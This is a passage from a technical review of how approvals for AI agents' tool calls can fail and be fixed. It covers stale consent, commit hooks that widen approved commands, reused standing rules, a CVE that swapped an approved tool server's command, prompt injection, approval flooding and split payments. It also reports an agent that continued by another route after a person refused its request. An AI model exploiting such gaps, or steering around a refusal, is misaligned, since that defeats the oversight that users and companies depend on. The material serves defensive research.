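Storing the 12 account numbers instead of the description would save the other 328 accounts. However, if one of the 12 customers logged in on Saturday, the executor would then delete an active account. It can avoid both mistakes by naming the accounts and repeating the condition:

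```sql
DELETE FROM accounts
WHERE id IN (:approved_ids)
  AND status = 'inactive';
```

If one customer has come back, this statement deletes the other 11, all of which the administrator approved.

### Aliases, defaults and file links

Many arguments are names that another system looks up. An email to "finance-team" goes to whoever is on that mailing list when the email is sent, and a payment to vendor-17 goes to whichever account the payee list shows for that vendor when the payment is made.

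An argument that the model leaves out can cause the same problem. If a refund tool treats a missing amount as "everything not yet refunded", the total depends on the order's balance when the tool runs. Even a runtime that fills in defaults before storing the call can miss defaults that a remote service applies.

A file name can also be a link that leads to a different file. *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz found six assistants that did not ensure that the file named in an approval request was the one they would change. Amazon, Google and Cursor treated this as a vulnerability and released fixes. Augment and Windsurf acknowledged Wiz's report but had not released a fix when the article appeared in July 2026. Anthropic instead argued that a user who trusts a directory and approves an edit is responsible for that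 decision, which put the case "outside our threat model".

Anthropic has a point, because a project the user trusts can already do a great deal on their computer, for example through its build scripts. But the approval request covers only one edit to one file, and the software can identify that file before asking. Wiz recommends following links before requesting approval and flagging any write outside the project. This would give users the information they need to take the responsibility Anthropic assigns them.

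An approved call can have an effect the person didn't approve even if nothing changes before it runs. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* examines 17 fixed security advisories from three deployed agent products. In 12 of them, the approval did not cover the effect even though nothing had changed since the person gave it. In the other five, the approval remained usable after the facts behind it had changed. These are selected cases, so the proportions may not hold for other products, but they suggest that the software has to work out what a call will do before asking for approval, as well as check again before execution.

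### EffectGuard

*Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* proposes a layer of code called EffectGuard, which wraps an agent's tools and handles risky actions in three steps:

1. It performs a dry run, which works out what the call would change without changing it. For the deletion, this produces the list of 12 accounts.
2. It asks the person to approve that effect.
3. Immediately before execution, it works out the effect again and checks that the approval still covers it.

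The third step lets the call proceed only if the person approved every change it would make now. On Sunday, the call would make 340 deletions and the person approved only 12, so EffectGuard stops it. If the call would instead make just 11 of the 12 approved deletions, it can go ahead.

To test this, the researchers collected 1,377 valid tool proposals from language models in four controlled domains, using tools with four kinds of interface. They compared several forms of approval:

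| What the approval covered | Unsafe, broader effects | Harmless cases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The tool, the session or the arguments | 7.8% of proposals | Not reported |
| The resolved arguments | Some, and the method applied to only 49.0% of cases | Not reported |
| A locked snapshot of the data | None | Some |
| The effect, with EffectGuard | None | None |

The 7.8% comes to about 107 proposals. Approving the exact arguments was no safer than approving the whole session, because the arguments stayed the same while what they referred to changed. The researchers controlled the surroundings, so the figure doesn't estimate how often this problem would occur at a company.

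Tools that accepted a changeable reference created many more opportunities for stale consent than tools that took concrete values. A developer could therefore avoid much of the problem by having `delete_accounts` accept only account numbers.

Existing tools can get some of that benefit if the person approves resolved arguments. The software looks up each name before asking for approval and stores the result, such as the individual members of finance-team. This method worked well where it applied, but it still allowed unsafe effects when a reference could point to something else after the lookup or when the tool filled in a default.

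### When any change blocks the action

Snapshot locking blocks a call if the data behind it has changed since the person saw it. This is safe as long as the snapshot includes everything relevant, but many of the changes that block a call don't matter, such as a spelling correction to a customer's name while a deletion waits for approval.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured the downside of this caution. For 16 kinds of infrastructure operation, such as restarting a job or deleting a file, they changed the data just before the agent's write. Some changes made the action unsafe, while others were harmless. For example, an agent might be about to release a dataset that has passed its validation. A new audit entry and a failed validation both raise the dataset's version number, but only the failed validation is a reason to stop.

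| Condition that the database checked with the write | Harmless changes that blocked the action |
|---|---|
| Nothing in the system has changed | 100% |
| This record still has the same version | 80% |
| The action's own safety conditions still hold | 0% |

All three checks stopped every unsafe write in the main test, which covered dangers the researchers had declared in advance. The researchers then tested five more dangers that the safety conditions did not mention, and the third check missed all five. A version check does not need a list of dangers, but it detects only changes to the record whose version it compares.

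The check and the write also have to happen in one step. When the program checked the conditions first and wrote in a separate step, 45.5% of trials ended in an unsafe write, the same share as with no check. The researchers had timed the changes to fall between the two steps, so this is a worst case. EffectGuard's last check has the same weakness unless the executor can check and write in one step.

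Zheng and colleagues also compared version numbers that the model wrote in its proposal with those that the runtime recorded when it read the data. Using the model's numbers allowed unsafe writes in 4.9% of decisions, compared with none using the runtime's, because some models wrote a version other than the one they had seen.

If the data is held by another company's service, only that service can check the data and change it in a single step. *AID-Guard* (2026), a design for authorising agents' actions, therefore requires the service to enforce the approved version or a lock whenever the authorisation depends on data that can change.

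A change can also remove the reason for an approval without altering the action's effect. The company might put vendor-17 on a blocklist after a manager approves a payment of 20. The payment would still go to the same account, but the manager would no longer want it. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (Shu, 2026) tested 4,403 cases in which a change after approval should have stopped the action. Checking only that the action was the same let 60.5% of them run. Also checking the permissions and policies behind the action let none run and accepted all 5,899 cases that were still valid.

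Shu created both the check and the changes in that experiment. On other researchers' test suite, the same check let through 25% of the invalid effects because the suite included conditions that the check did not cover. Zheng and colleagues' check missed the five undeclared dangers for the same reason.

### A commit hook that adds a file

In the deletion example, the effect differs only if something changes during the wait. Software projects can also contain scripts that add to a command's effect every time it runs, even if nothing changes during the wait.

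Programmers use Git to record a project's history. A commit saves a chosen set of changes to that history, and Git can run a script called a pre-commit hook just beforehand. Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, gave Claude Code a project whose hook selected every changed file for the next commit. The project also contained a file of rough notes with an edit that nobody had chosen to commit. The agent's task was harmless, nobody tried to attack it, and Claude Code's settings allowed one exact commit command, `git commit -m "wip"`.

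The commit included the notes in nine of 20 runs. In eight of these, the agent issued exactly the approved command. In the ninth, it added a harmless status command at the end, which Claude Code also allowed.

The hook worked every time the agent made a commit. In ten of the other runs, the agent tried a narrower command that would have committed only the file it had worked on, but Claude Code refused it because it didn't match the approved text. In the remaining run, the agent never tried to commit. The 45% therefore measures how often the agent chose the approved wording. The permission check blocked the more careful command and allowed the one that also committed the notes.

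Wang then designed a token that ties each approval to seven fields, including the tool, its arguments, the session and the agent. Replaying the recorded runs with this token reduced the rate from nine in 20 to eight in 20, which is not a significant difference (p = 1). The token stopped only the run with the added status command. It did block the use of approvals in other sessions and by other agents, but it couldn't detect the hook, because every field of the call was as approved. Git started the hook after the check, as a separate process that the token didn't cover. In a live run with the token active, the notes still went into the commit.

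The results of two of Wang's other tests had a similar cause. In one, a permitted test command started a script that read a file the permission didn't mention. In the other, the name of a permitted command pointed to a different program than usual. Both happened in all 20 runs, and neither was visible in the command's text.

These rates come from one product and one model, in environments that Wang built to produce the problem. Summaries of earlier sessions also leaked into the 20 runs, so the runs may not be independent. People could also disagree about what the approval meant. Wang counts something as permitted only if the command's text names it, but a developer who installed the hook may expect every commit to include all changed files. Another developer on the project may not know the hook exists.

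A commit is easier to undo than many actions because it stays on the developer's computer until someone sends it elsewhere. Software could compare the committed files with those the person approved and undo the commit if they differ.

### Why the command alone can't settle the question

*Agent Approval Laundering* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives a general reason why checking the call can't solve this. Its example is `npm run build`, a command that prepares a JavaScript project for release. The project's own files define what the command does, and they can specify a script that runs first. That script uses only local files in one version of the example and fetches something from the internet in another.

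Suppose a company wants to allow the first version of the script and ask a person about the second. If the approval system receives only the command, its input is the same in both cases. Any fixed rule then gives the same answer for both, so it is wrong about one of them. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the chances of each answer are also the same in both cases. The proof doesn't apply if the system can read the script, so a developer could add the script's text or digest to the approval record.

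The researchers also compared 111 approvals with what the software did afterwards, using six broad classes of effect, such as file changes and network access. The explicit content of 40 approvals omitted at least one class of effect that occurred. Using general knowledge about the commands reduced this number to 17, and reading the project's configuration reduced it to 13.

In a separate test, they predicted the effects of 17 workflows before running them. The predictions were exactly right for 13, and using them reduced the number of effects the approvals missed from ten to three. But it also led to more interruptions. The policy requested another approval in 17 of 18 cases, and nine of those workflows did nothing beyond what the command already implied. A stricter rule requested one in only seven cases. However, of the seven workflows with an effect that the command alone had missed, it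 failed to request approval for two. The effect classes are also coarse, since a correct prediction of "network access" doesn't tell the person where their data will go.

Arguments other than build commands can also have effects of their own. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) treats code patches, database queries, shell commands and installation scripts this way. Its design requires a person or policy to authorise the exact effect on a particular snapshot of the target system, unless a validator limits what the content can do.

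### Web pages that change before the click

Research on how timing affects agents began with sequences of tool calls, for which *Mind the Gap* (2025) introduced a test set called TOCTOU-Bench. Its authors took 66 tasks from AgentDojo that need at least two calls, and judged that 56 of them could go wrong if something changed in between. *Mind the Gap* tested three defences with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024:

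- Rewording the user's request reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- A monitor that looked for risky pairs of calls detected 25% of them in the reference solutions and 14% in the agent's own plans.
- Combining two calls into one reduced the average time between the check and the action from 1.7 seconds to 0.07 seconds in a messaging environment.

Together, the defences reduced the share of runs containing a vulnerable sequence from 12% to 8%. This is a small improvement on a small set of tasks, and a vulnerable sequence means only that something could have changed. The study's most useful contribution is the third defence, which didn't rely on the model to plan more carefully.

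The problem is harder for agents that operate a web browser, because pages change on their own. An agent looks at a page, spends several seconds choosing an action, and then clicks. In those seconds, an advertisement may load where the button was, or the price may rise. A click's arguments can be just two screen coordinates, which stay the same whatever appears there.

In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source browser agents on nine pages they had built and five real websites. Three agents resisted changes in layout because they selected a page element directly instead of clicking at a position, so they either found the right button or failed to find any. But all ten failed when the information changed and the layout didn't. In one test, the user wanted a ticket only if it cost $600 or less. The price rose from $500 to $700 while the agent was deciding,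 and its click still reached the right button.

Jiang and colleagues then added a monitor to one of the agents. It recorded changes to the page while the agent was planning, and cancelled the click if it found any. All 14 test cases had produced a failure without the monitor, but none did in ten runs per case with it. Telling the model to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* found a similar weakness when permissions changed. When not told of the change, all five models in its study usually completed their tasks with unauthorised effects, even where they could have discovered the change by rereading the data.

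The monitor leaves a gap of about 0.13 seconds between its last check and the click. Browsers offer agents no general way to freeze a page or make a click conditional on its contents, although Jiang and colleagues suggest that browsers should provide one. The monitor can also cancel actions for harmless reasons, such as a refreshed advertisement. These agents acted without waiting for a person. If someone took ten minutes to approve each click, many ordinary pages would change in the meantime, and the monitor would keep cancelling approved actions. A more practical approach would be for the person to approve the item and a maximum price, and for the agent to check both just before it clicks.

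### Comparing the effect before it becomes permanent

A dry run imitates the action, so it may leave out something the real action triggers. With some databases, the software can instead make the real change provisionally, inspect it, and keep or discard it. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents EffectMatch, a system that does this.

In the EffectMatch example, a company approves changing invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". A database trigger, a rule that makes further changes automatically, also adds a notification that nobody approved. EffectMatch runs the update in a transaction, a group of changes that the database can commit or cancel as a whole. Before committing, it collects every change made in the transaction, including the trigger's. It finds two changes where the company approved one, so it cancels both.

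The researchers introduced three faults (an extra write, a missing row and a changed value) into three public database tasks without changing the submitted commands. A tool that checked only the commands let all 27 faulty runs commit, while EffectMatch stopped all 27 and committed all nine runs without faults.

EffectMatch requires the effect to equal the approved one, whereas EffectGuard also accepts part of the approved effect. The better rule depends on the task. A partial effect is fine when an agent deletes 11 of 12 approved accounts, but not when it pays 11 of 12 employees.

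Exact comparison requires preparing the correct results beforehand. For those three database tasks and 12 business tasks, the researchers worked them out from the request, the initial data and the business rules. In a larger test with 206 tasks, they used saved results from earlier correct runs, which a company handling a new request wouldn't have. EffectMatch also locks the tables it monitors until the transaction ends, so keeping a transaction open while waiting for someone's approval could block other people's work. The company therefore has to approve the expected effect before running the transaction.

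### Choosing what to bind

An approval can cover the call, the resolved arguments or the effect:

| What the approval covers | When this is possible | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The call | Always | A name, filter or link may lead somewhere else |
| The resolved arguments | When the software can look up each name and the tool accepts fixed identifiers | The service may apply a default, or a hook or trigger may add a change |
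| The effect | When the software can preview the change or hold it back | A change may happen where the software isn't looking |

Binding the call is worth doing for every consequential action because it takes little effort and works with any tool. It is sufficient only if the arguments fully determine the result. A transfer's arguments come close to doing so if the record contains the recipient's account number instead of a name such as vendor-17.

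Resolved arguments are a sensible default for recipients, accounts and files. They also make the card more useful, since a person can check a list of names more easily than a filter. But identifiers keep only the target fixed. If someone edits a report after the approval, the agent can send contents the person didn't approve, so the record also needs a digest of the file.

Binding an approval to the action's effect gives the most protection. This works best for databases and files because software can often inspect a change before it becomes permanent. It is most valuable for bulk changes, where a small difference in a filter can affect hundreds of records.

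Sometimes a dry run can't predict the result. A build may download whichever version of a package is newest when it runs. A remote service may offer no preview, so the only way to learn what a request does is to send it. The result may depend on someone else, for example when an email starts an automatic process at the recipient's company. In these cases, the card should state that the software can't predict the effect. A developer can reduce the uncertainty by fixing package versions or giving the agent a narrower tool.

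For remote services that can't hold back a change, EffectMatch limits the request in advance and examines the result afterwards. EffectMatch can't undo a wrong result, but it stops any later step that depends on it. If a payment provider's reply gets lost, the company may not know whether the vendor has received the money. EffectMatch then records the outcome as unknown and doesn't send the payment again automatically.

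## Can one approval safely cover later actions?

A developer whose agent runs the same tests forty times a day doesn't want to approve the command each time. Many products therefore offer a standing approval, usually as a button such as "Always allow" or "don't ask again". GitLab's *Persistent Approvals Across Sessions*, a design note for its coding agent, explains that the company wanted to save these choices to a file because users lost all their approvals at the end of each session and had to approve recurring work again.

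With a standing approval, as Wang points out, a person approves a pattern before any of the commands it will cover exist. The approval record can therefore contain only a rule, and the executor has to take the arguments from whatever the model proposes later. Zhu and colleagues require that X ⊆ S. S contains one action when a person approves one exact call, but under a standing approval it contains every action that matches the rule, and the person has read at most one of them.

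The runtime can still save each new call, check the saved copy against the rule and run that copy, so the call doesn't change between the check and the execution. It can also stop the agent from editing the rules. But it doesn't show the person a card for the new call, so their protection depends on how much the rule covers.

### What an approval of `npm test` can cover

Suppose Claude Code, a coding agent, is about to run `npm test`, which runs a JavaScript project's tests. The person can approve the command once or tell Claude Code to stop asking about commands that match `npm test *`. The asterisk stands for any text, so this rule covers more than the command shown. If the person chooses the second option, Claude Code saves the rule for future sessions anywhere in the same repository.

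The person can also write a narrower or broader rule by hand. In Claude Code's format, where `Bash` is the name of the shell tool, the choices look like this:

| What the rule matches | How the person sets it | What could then run without a question |
|---|---|---|
| Exact command | `Bash(npm test)` | `npm test` |
| Command prefix | `Bash(npm test *)` | `npm test` with any options, such as `npm test -- --coverage` |
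| Shorter prefix | `Bash(npm *)` | Any npm command, including `npm publish`, which releases the package to other people |
| Tool name | `Bash` | Any shell command, including one that deletes the project |
| Whole project | Accepting the project's trust dialog | Whatever the project's own settings allow |

The last row is different because someone else may have written the settings. Claude Code ignores a project's permissions until the person accepts a dialog that lists them. In VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, a trusted project can also start its own tool servers without a separate approval prompt. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* therefore advises people to review a project before trusting it.

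Agents often join several commands together, so a rule that approves the first must not cover the rest. Claude Code checks each part of `npm test && npm publish` separately, so a rule for `npm test *` doesn't approve `npm publish`. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, does the same for simple chains. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, it treats a script with more complicated features as one command, so a rule for `npm test` doesn't approve the script.

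Rules that try to restrict a command's arguments are less reliable, because the same request can be written in many ways. In an example from Claude Code's documentation, a rule meant to limit the download program `curl` to GitHub addresses stops matching if an option comes before the address, or if the address begins with "https" instead of "http". The documentation recommends using Claude Code's web-fetching tool instead, where a rule can name the permitted domain.

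As with `npm run build`, even an exact rule fixes only the command's text, not what the project's files make it do.

The card should show the whole rule before the person accepts it. Claude Code offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything the option would allow. According to Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, VS Code sometimes offers only "Allow Once" and "Skip", for example when it can't analyse a command safely. Codex may suggest a prefix, and OpenAI tells users to review it carefully. Codex rule files can also include examples of commands that should and shouldn't match, and Codex checks these examples when it loads the file. This is a good way to catch a rule that is broader than its author intended.

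### When an approved tool changes

A rule that names a tool or server is safe only while the name refers to the same thing. Cursor, an AI code editor, did not meet this condition in 2025. A project can give Cursor a list of tool servers, each with a name, a start command and the command's arguments. Cursor asked the person to approve each server once.

Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) found in *CVE-2025-54136* that Cursor tied this approval to the server's name and did not recheck the command or its arguments. If someone edited either, Cursor ran the new version without asking again, so a program the person had never approved could run under the same name.

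Cursor's advisory, GHSA-24mc-g4xr-4395, reproduced in the CVE Program's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), lists version 1.2.4 and earlier as affected. Making the edit required write access to the shared project or to files on the user's computer. Cursor released the fix in version 1.3 on 29 July 2025. When Charikov and colleagues tested it, any change to a server's configuration, even an added space, triggered a new approval request. Comparing configurations in a canonical form would avoid the request for an added space, but people rarely edit these files, so the extra requests are a minor inconvenience.

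This fix covers the configuration file on the user's computer. If the server runs elsewhere, its operator can change its tools without changing that file. For example, the operator might add an optional field for blind copies to a `send_email` tool that previously accepted one recipient. A standing approval for `send_email` would then also cover emails with hidden recipients.

*ETDI* (2025) warned that applications typically approved a tool by name and did not check its full definition again. *SchemaCaps* (2026) examined what current software does when an approved tool starts accepting more kinds of input. In VS Code, the approval still applies because the editor identifies the tool by its name. Claude Code's documentation also describes rules that match names, while Cursor's doesn't explain what happens when a tool changes. One GitLab setting approves "all current and future tools" from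 a server.

The simplest remedy is to save a digest of the tool's definition with the approval and ask again when it changes. *SchemaCaps* estimated how many new approvals this would require for a collection of existing tools:

| What the approval fixes | New approvals required |
|---|---|
| The whole definition | 2,004 |
| Only the inputs the tool accepts | 1,197 |

The other 807 changes affected only a title or description. A new description can change what the agent does, because the model reads it when deciding how to use the tool, though ignoring these changes would save people time. *SchemaCaps* proposes asking the person only when an update widens what the tool accepts. This reduces the number of questions further, but it would miss a server that changes its behaviour while editing only the description.

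A tool can also behave differently while its definition stays the same. *ProbeID* (2026) sent the same requests to tools on 16 servers over several weeks. From day 22 onwards, the results from seven tools had drifted from the originals, although every server still reported the same version. Drift is not always a problem, since a tool that reports current conditions should give new answers. Checking names, definitions or version numbers would not have detected it, so someone who gives a remote tool standing approval is also trusting whoever runs it.

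### Grants with limits in ASU

Kodathala and colleagues' ASU gateway offers a more restrictive kind of standing approval. When a person approves a call, they can also tick "allow similar". The gateway then builds a grant from the call they have just read, without the agent's involvement, and the person's phone signs the grant's digest along with the approval.

For the payment to vendor-17, a grant might look like this (the limits are invented):

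| Part of the grant | What later calls may contain |
|---|---|
| Tool | `transfer` only |
| Recipient | vendor-17 only |
| Amount | Up to 20 per payment |
| Payment note | Any text of up to 100 characters |
| Number of payments | At most 5 |
| Total | At most 100 |
| Session | The current one |
| Expiry | 24 hours after approval |

Under one approval, later actions may differ only in the amount, up to a cap, and in free text of limited length. Recipients, accounts, file paths and web addresses stay as the person approved them. This suits payments, where a wrong recipient usually does more harm than a slightly different amount. It suits email less well, because a harmful message can fit within the length limit. The researchers' formal proof that later actions stay within the approval does not cover the free text.

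The gateway also limits a user's combined activity. Under its default policy, a person must approve again after five actions or $200 within ten minutes, not counting actions that only read data. No grant can replace that approval, so an agent can't use several grants to get around the limit.

To test grants, the researchers had a simulated agent try to extend an earlier approval to a new recipient. With an approval that wasn't tied to a call, this always worked. They then compared ASU with a version that showed the same card but did not offer a grant:

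| Simulated approver | Attacks that succeeded without a grant option | With a grant option |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the main fields but sometimes misses a difference | 20% | 0% |
| Approves without reading 30% of the time | 30% | 70% |

Without a grant, the request with the new recipient arrived as an ordinary card, and the first approver sometimes missed the change. With a grant, none of these attacks succeeded. The second approver did worse because carelessly approving a grant also approved its later uses.

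The percentages come from 20 trials each and depend on the mistakes the researchers built into the simulated approvers, but the reason for the opposite results would apply to real approvers too. A grant gives an attentive person fewer decisions to get wrong, but it makes each mistake more harmful. A sensible card would therefore offer a grant only for recipients the company already knows, and keep the limits low.

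### Conleash's ordered permissions

ASU fixes most arguments, but a coding agent may need to read hundreds of files whose names nobody knows in advance. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents Conleash, a software layer between an agent and its tools that lets a person widen a permission in steps. If the agent wants to search one file, the person can allow that file, its folder or a larger area.

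Conleash describes each call by four properties, which together form its boundary:

- **Source:** where the data comes from, such as one file, its parent folder or the whole computer.
- **Destination:** where the data goes, such as the agent's own context, an internal network or the internet.
- **Sensitivity:** whether the data is sensitive. If the agent compresses a sensitive file, Conleash treats the compressed copy as sensitive too.
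- **Effects:** whether the call reads, writes, deletes, runs code or starts another process.

The possible values run from narrow to broad. One file lies within its folder, and the folder lies within the computer. Mathematicians call this kind of ordered structure a lattice. If a new call has the boundary φ = (source, destination, sensitivity, effects) and an earlier permission has the boundary φ′, the permission covers the call when

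φ ⊑ φ′,

which means that each of the four properties of φ lies within the matching property of φ′. Being narrower in one property can't make up for being broader in another.

Suppose the person has allowed the agent to read non-sensitive files in `/project/sales/` and bring the results into its own context:

| Later call | Compared with the permission | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Search another file in `/project/sales/` | Every property is within it | Run |
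| Search `/home/` | The source is broader | Ask |
| Delete a file in `/project/sales/` | The permission doesn't include deletion | Ask |

The four properties can describe two unrelated folders the same way, so Conleash also stores a more specific pattern, such as the folder's path. A person can also add prohibitions that override every permission, such as "never send files outside /project/ to external recipients".

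Li and colleagues compared Conleash with the usual interface, which offers "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow", in a study with 16 people. Each participant did three tasks with each interface, and the researchers varied the order and the pairing of tasks with interfaces. People chose "Always Allow" in 46.3% of decisions with Conleash, compared with 13.3% with the usual interface. Conleash permitted 41.9% of tool calls without asking, based on participants' earlier choices. Of the 16 participants, 15 preferred Conleash.

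Each "Always Allow" in this study covered only actions within a stated boundary, and anything outside it led to another question. More frequent use is therefore less worrying than it would be if each choice covered a whole tool. However, the study was small and did not establish that people chose the right boundaries. This matters because 13 of the 16 participants had said beforehand that they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts.

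The researchers also replayed 50 recorded work sessions from six developers. By their definition, 291 calls went beyond what the developer had already permitted. Conleash detected 278 of them, while approval by tool name detected none because a rule for a whole tool doesn't depend on a call's arguments. The test also favors Conleash, since the researchers used its own idea of a boundary to decide which calls counted.

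Ordinary code makes Conleash's final decision, but a language model first has to translate many calls into the four properties. If the model labels a call wrongly, Conleash may ask an unnecessary question or miss a call it should have stopped. Conleash can't express a time limit such as "allow for today", though ASU's grants can. It also assumes that tool servers aren't malicious, so it doesn't protect against a server that changes its tools after approval.

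### Other sessions and other agents

Even a rule that permits only a narrow action can be available to too many agents for too long. Claude Code's saved rules don't record the session in which the person approved them, and Claude Code doesn't check which agent is making a call when it matches the call to a rule. In Wang's tests, a rule written before the session began still worked in all 20 runs, without Claude Code asking the person again. When the main agent handed a permitted script to a subagent, a helper with no permission of its own, the script ran in 18 of 19 runs.

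Whether these are failures depends on what the person meant. Claude Code users are told that saved rules apply to future sessions, and someone who lets an agent run the tests may not care which helper runs them. Wang assumes an approval covers only the original session and agent unless the person has extended it. This is a reasonable default for a payment, but it would defeat the purpose of a saved rule for `npm test`.

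Wang's approval token stopped this kind of reuse, although it could not stop the commit hook, which changed none of the fields the token checks. In the replayed runs, the token blocked every use by another agent and every use in another session. It also blocked the call in all six additional live runs. The evidence about sessions is weaker because Wang gave the token an invented earlier session instead of recording a real approval in one session and trying to use it in another.

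Old permissions also make prompt injection more dangerous. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that these permissions raised the success rate of prompt injection by up to 35.1 percentage points.

A developer can reduce this risk by limiting a standing approval to the current agent and session by default, and letting the person extend it for routine work. People also need a way to find and remove old approvals. Claude Code lists every saved permission rule with the file it came from, and removing a rule takes effect from the agent's next tool call. An expiry date is more dependable because the approval ends even if everyone has forgotten it.

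## What can go wrong when the person approves exactly what runs?

A person can approve a harmful proposal even when the card is accurate and the record is unaltered. For example, hidden instructions in an email could lead an agent to propose paying 2,000 to account-94. The person may approve the payment even if the card shows a warning that the company has never paid this account before.

### How often people accept a visible threat

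Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

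Anthropic published this study to support its decision to make an automated reviewer the default. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, where mistakes couldn't harm their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

Players of a browser game did much better, missing about one threat in three on average. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, August 2026) analysed more than 40,000 runs in which a player approved or refused a coding agent's commands against the clock. Players approved 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, but 35% of those that went beyond the task, such as reading stored credentials. They most often missed a command that ran a script from the project's own files, approving it 64.7% of the time even though the agent's log, just above the approval question, showed that the script sent data to an outside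 address.

These figures don't show how often people miss threats at work. The players had volunteered and knew the game contained threats. About 34% of the commands were threats, whereas a developer might go months without seeing one, so it was easier to stay alert in the game. The time limit, however, probably made threats easier to miss. The differences between kinds of command are more informative than the overall rate, because all the players faced the same conditions.

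Players also refused many safe commands. Only 20.8% caught every threat while refusing at most a fifth of the safe commands, and 45% refused a routine command that clears out old build files. Refusing every command would stop every attack, but it would also stop the agent from doing any work.

People may approve actions that go beyond what they requested even when the interface avoids technical language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, and the interface described each one in plain words. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved those seven 40.3% of the time. The rate is about 32% excluding a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many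 people would welcome. But around a third of these participants let the agent read bank transactions or private messages that the task didn't require.

People may also fail to suspect the agent. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks with an agent that an attacker had compromised, and only 8.6% noticed the deception. The study did not measure how people responded to an accurate card. In the study, warnings worked best when they interrupted the person and were easy to verify, so a warning about account-94 could include the phone number the company already has for the supplier.

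### Approval fatigue and flooding

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention from answering too many requests. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Most of the prompts were probably harmless, so the 97% doesn't prove carelessness. The fall in refusals from 17% to 5% is better evidence, because every tester saw a dangerous command.

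Developers who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said the same. Developers who knew of a security incident or a concerning practice involving agents were more likely to report this than those who didn't (70% against 43%). That may be because people who rely heavily on agents also hear more about their failures, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents.

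Some people get so many approval requests that they turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and linked 80 of them to users who had let agents act without asking first.

An agent can also flood the person with approval requests, either because an attacker controls it or because it keeps retrying a failed task. Kodathala and colleagues could measure this in seven of the runtimes they audited, and none limited the number of requests within a run. In five, a single model turn produced 20 pending approvals. Microsoft's toolkit, which did well on binding, accepted 50 requests and left any limit to the application.

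Each request gives the approver another chance to make a mistake. If a person wrongly approves a harmful request with probability *p*, and each decision is independent, the probability of at least one wrong approval in *n* requests is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 20%, this is 20% for one request, 49% for three and 99% for twenty. Fatigue would raise *p* and make the later figures worse.

The researchers' ASU gateway allows one pending approval card per session, merges identical requests, accepts at most six calls a minute and locks the agent out after three refusals. In tests with a simulated approver, flooding the approver with requests always succeeded without these limits and 45% to 60% of the time with them. The researchers chose how often this approver missed a difference, and with 20 trials, the 95% interval for the success rate under the default settings is 39% to 78%. The limits are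 easy to add and clearly worth having, but an unreliable approver can still approve a bad request.

Refusing a request may not stop the agent from pursuing the same result another way. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) includes an account from one person who refused several requests, saw the agent continue by another route, and could not tell whether it still respected the boundary. A refusal stops only one call, but the person may have meant to prohibit the result. The card could let the person choose between refusing the call and prohibiting the result, with the second choice adding a rule that the executor enforces.

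### Small actions that add up

Suppose a company requires approval for payments above 1,000. Two payments of 600 to the same account would both go through without approval, although together they exceed the limit. A rule that checks one call at a time can't detect this, so the executor needs a running total.

Kodathala and colleagues tested payments split in this way, and the split payments succeeded in every trial without a combined limit and in no trial with one. In Google's payments protocol, AP2, a user's mandate can set a budget, but the developer's application has to store what the agent has already spent and include it in the next check. Otherwise, two payments that each fit the budget can both pass, even if their sum exceeds it.

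The total also has to cover every session and agent that can spend the money. If each agent has its own allowance of 1,000, five agents can spend 5,000. If a person reviews each payment, the card should show the recent total, since a fourth payment of 600 can look as reasonable as the first.

### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

A running total works for money, but other harmful combinations of actions have no number to add up. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. Hidden text in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into `report.csv`. Later, the agent asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The user has approved that recipient, the tool is allowed and the file name is unremarkable, but the problem is how the agent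 made the file several steps earlier.

The study's remedy, the Cumulative Consent Ledger (CCL), keeps a trusted record of every call and of the sources behind each file. If the agent writes a file *z′* after reading files *z₁* to *zₖ*, the recorded sources *L* follow the rule

*L*(*z′*) ⊇ *L*(*z₁*) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*zₖ*).

The new file therefore inherits the sources of everything the agent read to make it, even if the agent copied only part of the content. Before a consequential action, a monitor compares this record of sources with the user's original restriction and classifies the action as allowed, a violation, or, if the record is incomplete, unknown.

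The approval screen quotes the restriction and shows the exact action and their combined result in one place. For the auditor's email, it would show that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows, and the person could open the events behind that statement. The screen doesn't label the action a violation, so the decision remains with the person.

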